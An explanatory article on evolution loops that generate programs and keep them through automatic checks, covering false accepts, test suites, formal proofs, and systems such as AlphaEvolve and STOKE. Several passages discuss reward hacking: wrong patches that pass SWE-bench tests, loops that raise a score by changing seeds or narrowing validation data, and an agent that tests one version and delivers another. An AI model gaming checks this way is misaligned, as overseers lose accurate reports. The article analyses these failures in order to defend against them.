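# Verifier-gated evolution loops: selecting generated programs by automatic acceptance checks

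## How a loop of proposing, checking and keeping programs works

A verifier-gated evolution loop produces computer programs by repeated trial and selection. One component writes a program, an automatic check examines it, and a fixed rule decides whether to keep it. The kept programs shape the next attempts. Engineers and researchers use such loops to repair bugs, speed up existing software, search for mathematical constructions and tune the training of AI models. The method comes from evolutionary computation, a family of search techniques that imitate variation and natural selection.

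A *candidate* is a program that the loop tries. The *proposer* writes candidates, using random mutation in older systems and a language model in most current ones. The *verifier* is the code that examines a candidate and returns evidence about it, such as a pass or fail, a running time, an error message or an input on which the candidate fails. The *gate* is the rule for keeping or discarding the candidate based on this evidence. The *score*, or fitness, is the number used to rank accepted candidates. The *intended goal* is what the people running the loop want from the program, whether or not the verifier measures it.

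Many systems combine several of these into one number. *OpenEvolve+CHECKMATE*, the system in *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (2026), keeps them separate. Its verifier marks each answer a program gives as correct or incorrect and lists the parts of the formal specification that a wrong answer violates. Separate scoring functions contribute to the number used to choose the winner. A gate can also have several conditions. In *Veritas* (2026), a loop ran for 32 rounds to improve a system that writes verifiers. The loop kept an edit only if the system's agreement with official labels rose on average over four benchmarks and fell on none of them, and if the loop's regression checks passed.

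### One incumbent, one challenger

The simplest loop holds a single program, the *incumbent*, which is the best candidate so far. Each round produces one challenger.

```
incumbent = starting program
best      = score(verify(incumbent))

repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate = propose(incumbent)
    evidence  = verify(candidate)
    if evidence shows a pass on every required test
       and score(evidence) is strictly better than best:
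        incumbent = candidate
        best      = score(evidence)

return incumbent
```

The two conditions after "if" are the gate. Theorists call this scheme the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, because it has one parent and one offspring, but they treat ties differently. *On Proportions of Fit Individuals in Population of Evolutionary Algorithm* (2015) uses the strict rule above. In *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (2017), the offspring replaces the parent unless it is worse, so the search can move between programs with equal scores.

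Either way, the loop is a greedy hill-climber, meaning that it never accepts a worse program in order to reach a better one later. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that ran about a hundred experiments on the design of an image classifier over about ten weeks, keeping a change only if it beat the current best design. The agent kept between 32 and 38 percent of proposals in the early phases, but only 12 percent in the last one. In the later phases, every proposal extended the current best design, and the agent never returned to a discarded branch, even during long periods without improvement. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the keep-or-discard rule, though they studied only one run of one agent.

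### A sorting function over four rounds

Suppose the intended goal is a function that sorts any list of numbers into ascending order as fast as possible. The verifier runs each candidate on three lists, [2, 1], [3, 1, 2] and [1, 3, 2], checks the outputs, and counts how many times the candidate compares two numbers. The total count is the score, a stand-in for speed that anyone can work out on paper. A candidate passes the gate if all three outputs are correct and its score is lower than the incumbent's.

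The starting program is bubble sort, which makes *n* − 1 passes through a list of *n* numbers. On each pass, it compares neighbours and swaps any pair in the wrong order.

| Round | Candidate | Tests passed | Comparisons | Gate's decision | Sorts every list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Bubble sort, full passes | 3 of 3 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 | (incumbent) | Yes |
| 1 | Bubble sort, each pass one step shorter | 3 of 3 | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 | Keep | Yes |
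| 2 | Returns the list unchanged | 0 of 3 | 0 | Discard | No |
| 3 | A single pass of bubble sort | 3 of 3 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | Keep | No |
| 4 | Merge sort | 3 of 3 | 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 | Discard | Yes |

The round 1 candidate works because each pass moves the largest remaining number to its final place, so the next pass can stop one step earlier. The round 2 candidate is useless even though it has the best score of the run, and a loop that ranked candidates by score alone would have kept it.

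The round 3 program is a *false accept*, a bad candidate that gets through the gate. Its single pass is enough for all three test lists because the smallest number in each needs to move at most one place. But it turns [3, 2, 1] into [2, 1, 3], and it sorts only 512 of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten distinct numbers. The verifier's evidence of three correct outputs and five comparisons was accurate, so the fault lies in the choice of test lists. Passing the gate without achieving the intended goal is *gaming the gate*, which many sources call reward hacking. It doesn't require intent, since a random edit that deleted the outer loop would have produced the same program.

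In round 4 the proposer offers merge sort, which splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. It is correct, and on long lists it needs far fewer comparisons than bubble sort. Its count of 6 would have beaten the incumbent of round 2, but it loses to the broken function's 5. Rejecting a good candidate like this is a *false reject*, and it happens here because the loop mistakenly accepted the broken function earlier.

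More rounds will not fix this either. Any function that sorts correctly by comparing numbers needs at least *n* − 1 comparisons on a list of *n*, or at least 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 on these lists, so no such function can strictly beat the incumbent. Unless a candidate sorts without comparing numbers, every function the gate accepts from now on will be wrong. Accepting ties would let a correct function with a count of 5 take over, but the broken one could then replace it through another tie. A *held-out check*, a test that the search never uses and that someone runs on the winner, would expose the problem. Here the list [3, 2, 1] would be enough.

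### Why an accepted flaw spreads

The harm from a false accept depends on how people use the check's result. If a programmer asks a language model for fifty sorting functions, tests them all once and uses those that pass, a faulty function that passes doesn't make the other forty-nine any worse. In an evolution loop, the result selects parents, so the proposer writes the next candidate from the faulty function. If a developer also uses the result to train the proposer, one wrong verdict can affect programs for quite different tasks.

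Selecting parents compounds errors because offspring inherit whatever flaws the check missed. Suppose one in fifty accepted edits carries a hidden flaw. A one-off filter leaves about one flawed program in fifty. A single-incumbent loop that has accepted twenty edits ends with a flawed program about one time in three (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33), if the flaws are independent and no later edit removes one. A later edit can remove a flaw, but a repair that the verifier cannot detect does not raise the score, and the gate rejects any repair that lowers it, as it rejected merge sort. Assuming independence also understates the risk, because a flaw that improves the score is more likely to be accepted than an ordinary edit.

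Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that such losses can add up even when the gate works perfectly by its own measure. They distinguish a program's true score, the number of tasks it eventually solves, from its measured score, the number it solves within a time limit. In one example, the starting program solves all ten tasks, but each too slowly to meet the limit. In every round, the candidate becomes fast enough on one more task and stops solving another. After *i* rounds, the program solves *i* tasks in time, fails on *i*, and solves the remaining 10 − 2*i* too slowly, so its measured score is *i* and its true score is 10 − *i*. The gate accepts every candidate because the measured score rises each round. After five rounds, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the true score has fallen from 10 to 5.

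Moser and colleagues call a gate *sound* if it accepts only real improvements, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. The gate in this chain is both with respect to the measured score. It compares each candidate only with its immediate predecessor, and only on that score, so the original ten solved tasks never come back into the comparison. The proof shows that such a chain exists, but not how often real proposers would produce one.

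Safdar and Saadeldin's run had a milder problem, which shows that an accepted edit can become a flaw when the conditions it was tested under no longer hold. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, the agent found that removing drop-path, a technique that randomly skips parts of the network during training, raised accuracy by 0.46 percentage points. Accepting the change was correct for that test. The agent then carried its settings over to a larger model and a harder benchmark with a hundred classes, where the same removal lowered accuracy by 0.60 percentage points. The agent did not flag a problem when the scale changed, and it began rechecking old decisions only after a human told it to.

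The risk grows with the number of accepted edits in a program's ancestry, which can be much smaller than the number of rounds. In the single-incumbent loop, the current program inherits every accepted edit. Many current systems instead keep an *archive*, a store of accepted programs from which they draw later parents and examples for the proposer. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) traced 121 runs of 100 iterations each across four such systems. The median chain of parents from the best program back to the start was 6 edits long on mathematical tasks and 4 on competitive programming. Most of the effort went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program. If one accepted edit in fifty introduces a flaw, a program that inherits six edits has about an 11 percent chance of containing one, rather than a third.

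### From genetic programming to autoresearch

The idea of evolving programs is decades old. Koza (1994), in *Genetic programming as a means for programming computers by natural selection*, treated a wide range of problems as searches for a highly fit program. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, runs each to measure its fitness, and creates the next generation by copying the better ones, mutating them, and swapping parts between pairs.

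In 2009, *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, by Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, brought this approach to ordinary software with the repair system that became known as GenProg. The system took a buggy C program, one test that exposed the bug, and a handful of tests for behaviour the program had to keep. It evolved a population of 40 variants by deleting, inserting and swapping statements already in the program. A variant's fitness was a weighted sum of the tests it passed, with weight 10 for the test that exposed the bug and 1 for each of the others. GenProg discarded variants with a fitness of zero, gave fitter variants a better chance of becoming parents, and stopped when a variant passed every test. It produced repairs for all ten programs in the trial, about 63,000 lines in total, and a successful attempt took on average 37 fitness evaluations and 185 seconds. Some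 of the repairs fixed the bug by removing features that no test covered.

About 32 percent of GenProg's variants failed to compile. Language models changed how programs are proposed. In 2023, Google DeepMind showed with a system named FunSearch that a language model could propose programs and help find new results on an open mathematical problem. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) extended the method from single functions to whole codebases. Automatic evaluators verify and score each program, and a database determines which ones go into later prompts.

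The simplest of the well-known recent loops is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which dates from March of that year. An AI agent works overnight to improve the training of a small language model. It may edit the file that contains the model and its training code, but not the file that contains the data preparation and evaluation. Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes and measures validation bits per byte, roughly how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text outside its training data. If the number falls, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it discards it and tries something else. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night.

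Here the gate and the score are the same number, which measures only part of the intended goal. The fixed time limit makes experiments comparable whatever the agent changes, but Karpathy points out that it also makes the loop look for the best model that one particular machine can train in five minutes. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that a two-day run of 700 experiments found 20 improvements, and that the same 20 changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11 percent. This result from outside the gate suggests that at least some of the improvements were not quirks of the small model. Still, the loop has little protection against misleading gains. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), which extends autoresearch, warns that loops with a single score can raise it by changing random seeds or narrowing the validation data if no check keeps these fixed.

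Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning of machine-learning models that large laboratories had practised for years. According to Kahn, he replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his proposer is a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. The critics are right that the selection rule is the old one-parent, one-offspring scheme, but the proposer is different.

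The pattern spread to ordinary engineering within days, when Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, applied a variant of it to Liquid, the company's twenty-year-old template engine. As in the sorting example, the goal was to make the code faster while still passing its tests. Willison (2026) describes around 120 automated experiments, which led to 93 commits and made parsing and rendering 53 percent faster on the benchmark. Liquid had 974 unit tests, compared with three for the sorting function, and Willison thinks the effort would have been impossible without them.

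## What different checks establish, from unit tests to formal proofs

The single-pass bubble sort passed because the verifier ran it on only three lists. More test lists, an attempt to prove it correct for every list, or a reviewer who read the code would have exposed the bug. These checks differ in what people can conclude when a candidate passes and in how many candidates a loop can practically examine.

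| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler or static check | The program is well formed and breaks none of the built-in rules | Whether it does the task | Very low |
| Tests against known answers | Correct output on the tested inputs | Every other input | Low, once someone has written the tests |
| Direct check of an answer | This answer meets the stated conditions | The program's other answers, and conditions nobody stated | Usually low |
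| Benchmark or simulator | A measured value under particular conditions | Other conditions, and differences between simulation and reality | Seconds to days |
| Formal proof | The program meets its specification on every input the specification covers | Whether the specification matches the intended goal | High, though falling |
| Language-model judge | A model approved the candidate | Whether the model was right | A few model calls |

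### Compilers and tests

A compiler or static checker examines a program without running it. It catches malformed code, mismatched types and violations of any other rules its developers built in. This removes many candidates when the proposer is crude, as GenProg's was. But it reveals almost nothing about behaviour, so the "sorting function" that returns its list unchanged still compiles.

Tests run the program and compare its outputs with known answers or with a trusted reference program's outputs. A pass shows that the program was right on those inputs. Property-based testing checks more inputs. The tester states a property, such as "the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input", and a tool generates many inputs to look for a violation. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had a language-model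 agent infer such properties from existing code, and found bugs in the widely used Python packages NumPy, SciPy and Pandas.

Even the test suites of mature projects can be weak gates. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 bug-fixing tasks from twelve open-source Python projects, and it checks each fix by running tests from the project. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write incorrect patches for 49 of the tasks and ran them against those tests. For 14 tasks, about 28.5 percent, at least one wrong patch passed. In nine of the 14, a wrong patch passed in the first round. In the other five, one passed in later rounds, when the model could use the logs of failed attempts. All 14 come from two projects, astropy and Django, so the rate may be quite different in the other ten projects.

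Rajan also compared the results of 134 AI systems on the benchmark. Their success rate was about 14 percentage points higher on the 14 weak tasks than on the other 35, after adjusting for how hard human developers had rated each task. This suggests that AI systems get credit for wrong patches in practice, not only when someone goes looking for such patches. The evidence is indirect, because easier tasks may also have less thorough tests. Adjusting for difficulty cut the gap from 26 points to 14, and because the ratings are coarse, difficulty may explain some of the remaining gap too.

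### Checking an answer instead of a program

Some verifiers can check a solution without a known right answer to compare it to. For a factory schedule, a short program can confirm that no machine has two jobs at once and that every job gets done, even if finding a good schedule takes hours.

In OpenEvolve+CHECKMATE, the user writes a formal specification of a valid solution, and an existing constraint solver checks answers against it. For each training problem, the system runs the candidate program, checks the format of its answer, has the solver check the content, and then scores running time, memory use and quality. After three wrong answers in a row, it stops and counts the remaining problems as wrong. Because the solver only checks solutions and doesn't have to find them, the specification doesn't need the expert tuning that solving usually requires.

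The system in *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* evolved programs for two configuration problems from Siemens and a scheduling problem from the metalworking company voestalpine, using 15 to 25 training problems for each. The paper reports that the evolved programs outperformed the leading solvers by orders of magnitude on large or hard problems. The verifier had only established that the programs gave correct answers to the training problems, so the researchers tested the winning programs on separate problems, some of them six times larger than any in training. Ordinary tests leave a similar gap, but it matters less here because users can run the same check on every answer the program gives and reject any that fail.

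If the loop is searching for a mathematical object, the check can cover most of what matters about it. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) searched for mimetic operators, which are tables of coefficients that approximate derivatives in grid simulations of processes such as heat flow and preserve conservation laws exactly on the grid. The language model chose only the structure of each operator, such as how many special rows it has near the boundary, and an ordinary program calculated the coefficients. A separate verifier then tested algebraic identities, accuracy on sample equations, and whether the operator produced oscillations with no physical counterpart. It rejected any operator that failed an identity or produced such an oscillation, regardless of the other results. Because rounded arithmetic can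 only show that an identity holds approximately, de Curtò and de Zarzà rebuilt four leading candidates with exact fractions.

The study compared several ways of proposing structures, over 1,200 evaluations in total.

| Source of proposals | Accepted by the verifier |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.3% |
| Language models with no record of earlier candidates | 16.7% |
| Search based on expert knowledge | 50.0% |
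| Language models with full measurements of earlier candidates | 55.0% |

Without a record of earlier candidates, the language models did not do significantly better than chance, so most of their advantage seems to come from the verifier's measurements. Diagnosing individual failures helped little. After a failed proposal, the verifier accepted 20 of 42 repaired versions and 25 of 55 fresh proposals. de Curtò and de Zarzà warn that the comparison is not fully causal, because they generated the schedule of models and roles separately for each condition. The strongest operator came from a condition that gave the models less information and had an acceptance rate of only 26.7 percent, so the best result did not require a high acceptance rate.

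### Benchmarks and simulators

A benchmark measures a program's performance, not its correctness. The result holds for one machine and one dataset, as with autoresearch's five-minute training runs.

A simulator replaces a real measurement with a model of it, usually because the real measurement is too slow. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, a system that searches for faster versions of short pieces of machine code. Timing every candidate would slow the search too much, so STOKE estimates each one's running time by adding up the typical delays of its instructions. The estimate tracks real running time well, except when the processor can run unusually many or few of the instructions in parallel. When the search ends, STOKE therefore takes the candidates whose estimates are within 20 percent of the lowest, times them on a real processor and returns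 the fastest.

### Judgement by a language model

Some goals, such as readable code, are hard to express as tests. A loop can instead use a language model to judge whether a program meets them, but a pass then establishes only that the model approved the program. The evidence on how far to trust such judges is mixed.

*OpenComputer* (2026) describes software tasks for AI agents that operate a computer. In one, an agent had to rate and tag photos in the program darktable. The coded verifier failed it on four of the ten criteria, while a language-model judge correctly passed it on all four. The verifier had looked for the tags in the wrong database file, and fixing that bug removed all four false rejects.

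Rajan found the opposite while trying to repair weak SWE-bench tasks. A language model wrote extra tests to catch the wrong patches, and a language-model judge decided whether each test would work, without running it. According to the judge, this repaired 10 of 11 tasks. But 65 of the 105 new tests failed when Rajan ran them on the correct patches. One expected Django's function for escaping HTML characters to unescape them. Without the faulty tests, only 3 of the 11 tasks counted as repaired. Rajan then made further attempts, running each new test on the correct patch first, and this raised the total to 9. A loop that can run the code should do so before asking a model to judge it.

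### A proof covers only its specification

A formal proof can cover every possible input. Someone writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a tool proves that the code satisfies it. For C programs, Frama-C is a common choice. It turns the code and its specification into a list of logical statements and passes them to automatic theorem provers. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again.

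Proving a program correct used to take far more work than writing it. CompCert, a C compiler that its developers proved correct, has eight times as many lines of proof as of compiler code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Language models have made proofs much easier to write. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the hard part is now writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions.

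Specifications are easy to get wrong. Suppose the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that replaces every number with zero meets this specification, and a prover will confirm this for lists of any length. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

*AutoICE*, an evolution loop by Luo, Liang and colleagues (2025), does not guard against this problem. From a task description in plain language, a language model writes five C programs, each with its own specification. A program gets one point if Frama-C accepts its syntax and another if the proof succeeds. The loop carries over two of the best programs, and the model combines and revises others using Frama-C's error reports. The loop stops when a program reaches two points, or after five generations. In its best case, AutoICE produced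 proved programs for 90.36 percent of the tasks, compared with 85.36 percent for the best competing method. With a small Llama model, about 78 percent of its programs on the same benchmark passed the syntax check, but only 7.5 percent were proved.

The prompts include an instruction to keep the specification consistent with the task, but the gate does not check that it is. A trivial program with a matching trivial specification would get both points. The 90 percent figure is therefore the rate at which the loop found programs that satisfy their own specifications, and the rate for programs that do the task may be lower.

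Wang and Sun (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, measured this gap in a similar system. After each successful proof, a check compares the specification with the original request, clause by clause. Of 298 proved programs, it rejected 51. In 17 cases, the specification covered only general matters, such as safe memory access, and nothing specific to the task. In the others, it contradicted the request or was too unclear to match to it. An expert who reviewed all 298 without seeing the check's decisions agreed with 290 of them, though the check had accepted four specifications that contradicted the request. The check was also lenient in accepting specifications that covered only one branch of a task.

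Proof tools also reject some correct programs. Wang and Sun describe a function that finds the first position of a value in an array. The provers ran out of time when the code stepped through memory with a pointer, but a version with an explicit index passed. A loop that uses a prover as its gate will therefore favour code that is easy to prove.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem applied proofs to ordinary software on an unusual scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Published figures for the length of the proofs range from 180 million lines, in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*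 (2026), to a billion, in Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026).

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running small test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Such testing shows that a program survived the inputs it received, while the new proofs show that it ends normally on every input within their limits, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 of these test programs and only inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

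The proofs guarantee nothing about parts of a library that none of the 239 programs reach. They also don't establish that the outputs are right. An image decoder that turned every picture black could still meet the proven properties. The proofs apply to RISC-V machine code, but most personal computers and servers run x86 or ARM code. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Zellic published a proof covering a complete x86 program as it runs under Linux. Leip believes it is the first of its kind (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026).

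Keles is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified". The distinction matters for an evolution loop because a proof that a candidate never crashes is a valuable condition for acceptance, but a program that does nothing would also meet it, so the gate needs other checks too.

### Combining checks in one gate

Gates usually run the cheapest checks first, so that a program that doesn't compile never takes up an hour of simulation. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, recommends three tiers:

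1. **Validation** covers syntax, compilation, static analysis, and security and policy rules, before the full run. A program that fails gets a large negative score, such as −10,000, and AlphaEvolve ignores it.
2. **Verification** covers unit tests, functional tests and constraints on the solution. A program gets partial credit for the tests it passes.
3. **Evaluation** measures performance, by direct measurement, calculation, data kept apart from the search, or simulation.

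Partial credit in the second tier helps the search. A program that passes four tests out of five gets 0.8, which marks it as closer to correct than one that passes none. Google Cloud recommends treating even hard constraints this way, with penalties that shrink as the program gets closer to meeting them. But such a program is still wrong, and it can outscore a correct one if the loop adds partial credit to a performance score. Suppose the score is the fraction of tests passed plus the speed-up over the original program. A correct program that runs twice as fast scores 1 + 2 = 3. One that passes four tests out of five but runs three times as fast scores 0.8 + 3 = 3.8.

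Multiplying pass/fail scores prevents success in one stage from making up for failure in another. *EviACT* (2026), a system that repairs bugs, first runs the tests for the bug in question and then the project's full test suite. Each stage yields a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a failure, and the gate accepts a patch only if the product is 1.

A fixed penalty is less reliable because it has to be lower than every score a valid program could get. For example, if a delivery-planning loop uses negative total cost as its score, a valid plan that costs $250,000 scores −250,000. If the loop ranks by score alone, a program that crashes and receives −10,000 ranks far above that plan. Recording validity separately and checking it before comparing scores is safer. The agent instructions in *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) follow this rule by counting only the verifier's result as success, whatever the fitness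 value.

The gate also needs a rule for missing evidence. *SemaPLC* (2026), which generates code for industrial controllers, does not treat a missing or inconclusive check as a pass. It also cancels all earlier verdicts whenever the code changes and requires the delivered file to match the version that last compiled successfully, because otherwise an agent could test one version and deliver another.

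Validity needs its own check because many measures of quality make no sense for invalid outputs. A delivery route that skips half the stops is shorter than any complete route, so a score based on length would rank it first. "Visits every stop" is an *output invariant*, a property that every valid output must have whatever its quality. Giving invalid outputs a quality of zero is not enough if the loop averages quality over several problems. A program with a quality of 0.95 on nine problems and an invalid answer on the tenth averages 0.855, which beats a program with valid answers of quality 0.80 on all ten. If the goal requires a valid answer every time, the gate must reject the first program. The search can still use that program, as long as the loop doesn't return it as the winner.

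### STOKE: fast tests, then a proof

STOKE uses partial credit to guide its search and a proof to decide what counts as correct. It takes a short piece of x86 machine code without loops and looks for a faster equivalent by changing instructions at random. On its benchmarks, it could carry out fewer than 100 equivalence proofs a second, but nearly 500,000 test runs. It therefore starts with 32 tests and attempts a proof only when a candidate passes them all:

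```
if the candidate's output is wrong on any test:
    error = number of wrong bits, plus penalties for crashes
else:
    error = 0 if a prover shows that it matches the original on every input
            1 otherwise
```

Counting wrong bits tells the search when it is getting closer, which a proof's yes or no cannot do. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) writes the full cost, which STOKE tries to minimise, as a weighted sum:

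cost = *w*ₑ × error + *w*ₚ × running time

A fast but incorrect program can therefore have a lower cost than a slow, correct one. Schkufza and colleagues allow this on purpose, so while optimizing, STOKE may pass through incorrect programs on its way to better ones. It also sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. But it chooses its final program only from the correct ones.

STOKE optimized a multiplication routine from the cryptography library OpenSSL. Its code was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than the output of the compiler gcc at a high optimization setting, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version. The prover confirmed that the code was equivalent to the original.

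Partial credit can also mislead the search. When the task is to round a number up to the next power of two, the correct answer contains a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit per test, yet it contains no part of a correct solution for the search to build on. To save time, the prover treats 64-bit multiplication and division as unknown operations that always give the same result for the same inputs. This can make it reject a correct program that relies on ordinary arithmetic, such as one that replaces a multiplication with additions, but it cannot make it accept a wrong one. The prover also takes a shortcut by making an assumption about how programs address memory on the stack, and the proof is valid only if that assumption holds.

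When a proof fails, the prover returns an input on which the two programs differ, and STOKE can add this *counterexample* to its tests. Researchers call the general method counterexample-guided synthesis. It would have kept the sorting loop from accepting the single-pass bubble sort, which passed all three tests. A prover checking whether the function sorts every list would have returned a counterexample such as [3, 2, 1], and the loop would have discarded the function and added that list to its tests.

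The new test also changes the scores, so the loop has to measure the incumbent again. Bubble sort with shrinking passes needs 3 comparisons on [3, 2, 1], which raises its count from 7 to 10. Merge sort also needs 3, which raises its count from 6 to 9. When the proposer submits merge sort in the next round, it beats bubble sort, passes the proof and becomes the new incumbent. Any later candidate that makes the same mistake on [3, 2, 1] fails a quick test, so the loop doesn't have to run another proof on it. Schkufza and colleagues found that STOKE needed only a few failed proofs before its tests reliably predicted the prover's result.

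## How accepted programs steer the search

STOKE's counterexamples steer its search by ruling out later candidates. In a loop with an archive, accepted programs also steer the search, and the direction depends on which programs the archive keeps and how the loop chooses among them. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind developed from FunSearch, is the best-known system of this kind.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

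The user gives AlphaEvolve a program and a function that evaluates it. Comments in the program mark the blocks AlphaEvolve may edit, and all other code stays fixed. The evaluation function runs the program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. In a search for large graphs with a certain property, the function would run the program to produce a graph, check the property and return the graph's size. The starting program can be crude, with functions that return constants, as long as it runs.

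AlphaEvolve then repeats this cycle:

```
parent, examples = sample(archive)
prompt   = build(instructions, examples, parent, scores)
edit     = language_model(prompt)
child    = apply(edit, parent)
evidence = evaluate(child), cheap stages first
store child and evidence in the archive if it is promising
```

The prompt includes the parent, a few other stored programs, and their scores, and the user can add background such as equations or research papers. In Google DeepMind's example, the parent trains an image classifier to 86.2 percent accuracy, and the prompt also includes an earlier program that reached 79.6 percent. The language model returns two edits, one that increases the number of the network's main building blocks from three to six and another that switches to a training method that discourages large weights. Each edit pairs an exact passage of the parent's code with its replacement,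 so AlphaEvolve can apply it automatically.

The evaluation runs in stages, and only programs that do well on the easier tests move on to the harder ones. A language model can also grade qualities such as simplicity. Promising programs enter the archive with their scores and outputs.

Many cycles run at once because, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out, evaluation is often the bottleneck. The 2025 version used two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many proposals quickly, and the stronger but slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones.

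### FunSearch's smaller programs

FunSearch used the same basic cycle on a much smaller scale of program. Google DeepMind compares the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it evolves | One Python function | A whole file, in any language |
| Length of evolved code | Up to 10–20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
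| Evaluation of one program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on AI chips if needed |
| Scores | One | One or more |

AlphaEvolve can afford expensive evaluations because it needs far fewer samples. Users can spend around 100 hours of computing time on a single candidate.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied FunSearch to the cap set problem. The task is to find the largest possible set of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three lie on a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that gives each vector a priority. Fixed code then added vectors in order of priority and skipped any that would break the rule. Any function that ran therefore produced a valid set, though a bad one produced a small set.

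FunSearch found a set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 25 percent chance of finding it.

### Why the archive keeps more than the best program

A loop that keeps only its best program gets stuck when no single edit improves that program, even if a program it discarded was one edit away from a much better one.

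FunSearch reduces this risk by dividing its archive into *islands*, separate populations that evolve independently. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. An island can develop an approach for several hours without competing against the overall leader, but a poor approach does not use up the budget indefinitely.

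Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have the same score on every input. This stops a hundred near-copies of one program from crowding out everything else, since they count as a single group. The probability of choosing group *i*, with average score *s*ᵢ, is

*P*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T*, the temperature, controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. With two groups that score 10 and 8, the better one has a 73 percent chance at *T* = 2 and a 98 percent chance at *T* = 0.5. The temperature falls as the island fills up and then jumps back to its starting value, so the search alternates between exploring widely and concentrating on its best programs. Within the chosen group, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

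MAP-Elites, an algorithm from 2015, preserves variety more directly. The user chooses a few features of a program, such as its length or memory use, and the algorithm divides the archive into cells, one for each combination of feature values. Each cell holds the best program found so far with those values, and a new program competes only with the one in its own cell.

In the sorting example, suppose the archive had one cell for functions that rearrange the list in place and another for functions that build a second list. The broken single-pass bubble sort, with 5 comparisons, would still replace the correct version, with 7. But merge sort, with 6, would go into the empty second cell and remain available as a parent. If someone then added [3, 2, 1] to the tests and retested the archive, the broken function would fail and merge sort would replace it as the winner. Until then, the loop would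 return the broken function, because a more varied archive does not make the gate stricter.

AlphaEvolve's archive takes ideas from islands and MAP-Elites, though Google DeepMind has published few details. Google DeepMind found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the main one. It suggests this happens because programs with different strengths give the language model more varied examples to work from.

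Researchers outside Google often use OpenEvolve, an open-source system that implements AlphaEvolve's main ideas, including its combination of islands and MAP-Elites. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), for example, builds on it to look for matrices with as many ones as possible that do not contain a forbidden pattern.

### Mathematical results

AlphaEvolve's most prominent result in 2025 concerned matrix multiplication. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications, and for 56 years nobody found a method of this kind that used fewer for real or complex numbers. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48 for complex matrices, and improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes in total.

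AlphaEvolve found the multiplication method indirectly, through a program it evolved to search for such methods by gradually adjusting numbers. The evolution began with a standard program of this kind. Programs scored higher if they found methods with fewer multiplications and if they did so from a larger share of random starting points. The evaluation rounded each number in a proposed method to a whole or half number, so an almost correct method could not pass. The winning program came from 15 successive edits, which changed how it started, measured errors and adjusted the numbers.

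Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems in which the goal is to find an object that maximizes or minimizes some quantity. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent. Many of the matched results may already have been optimal.

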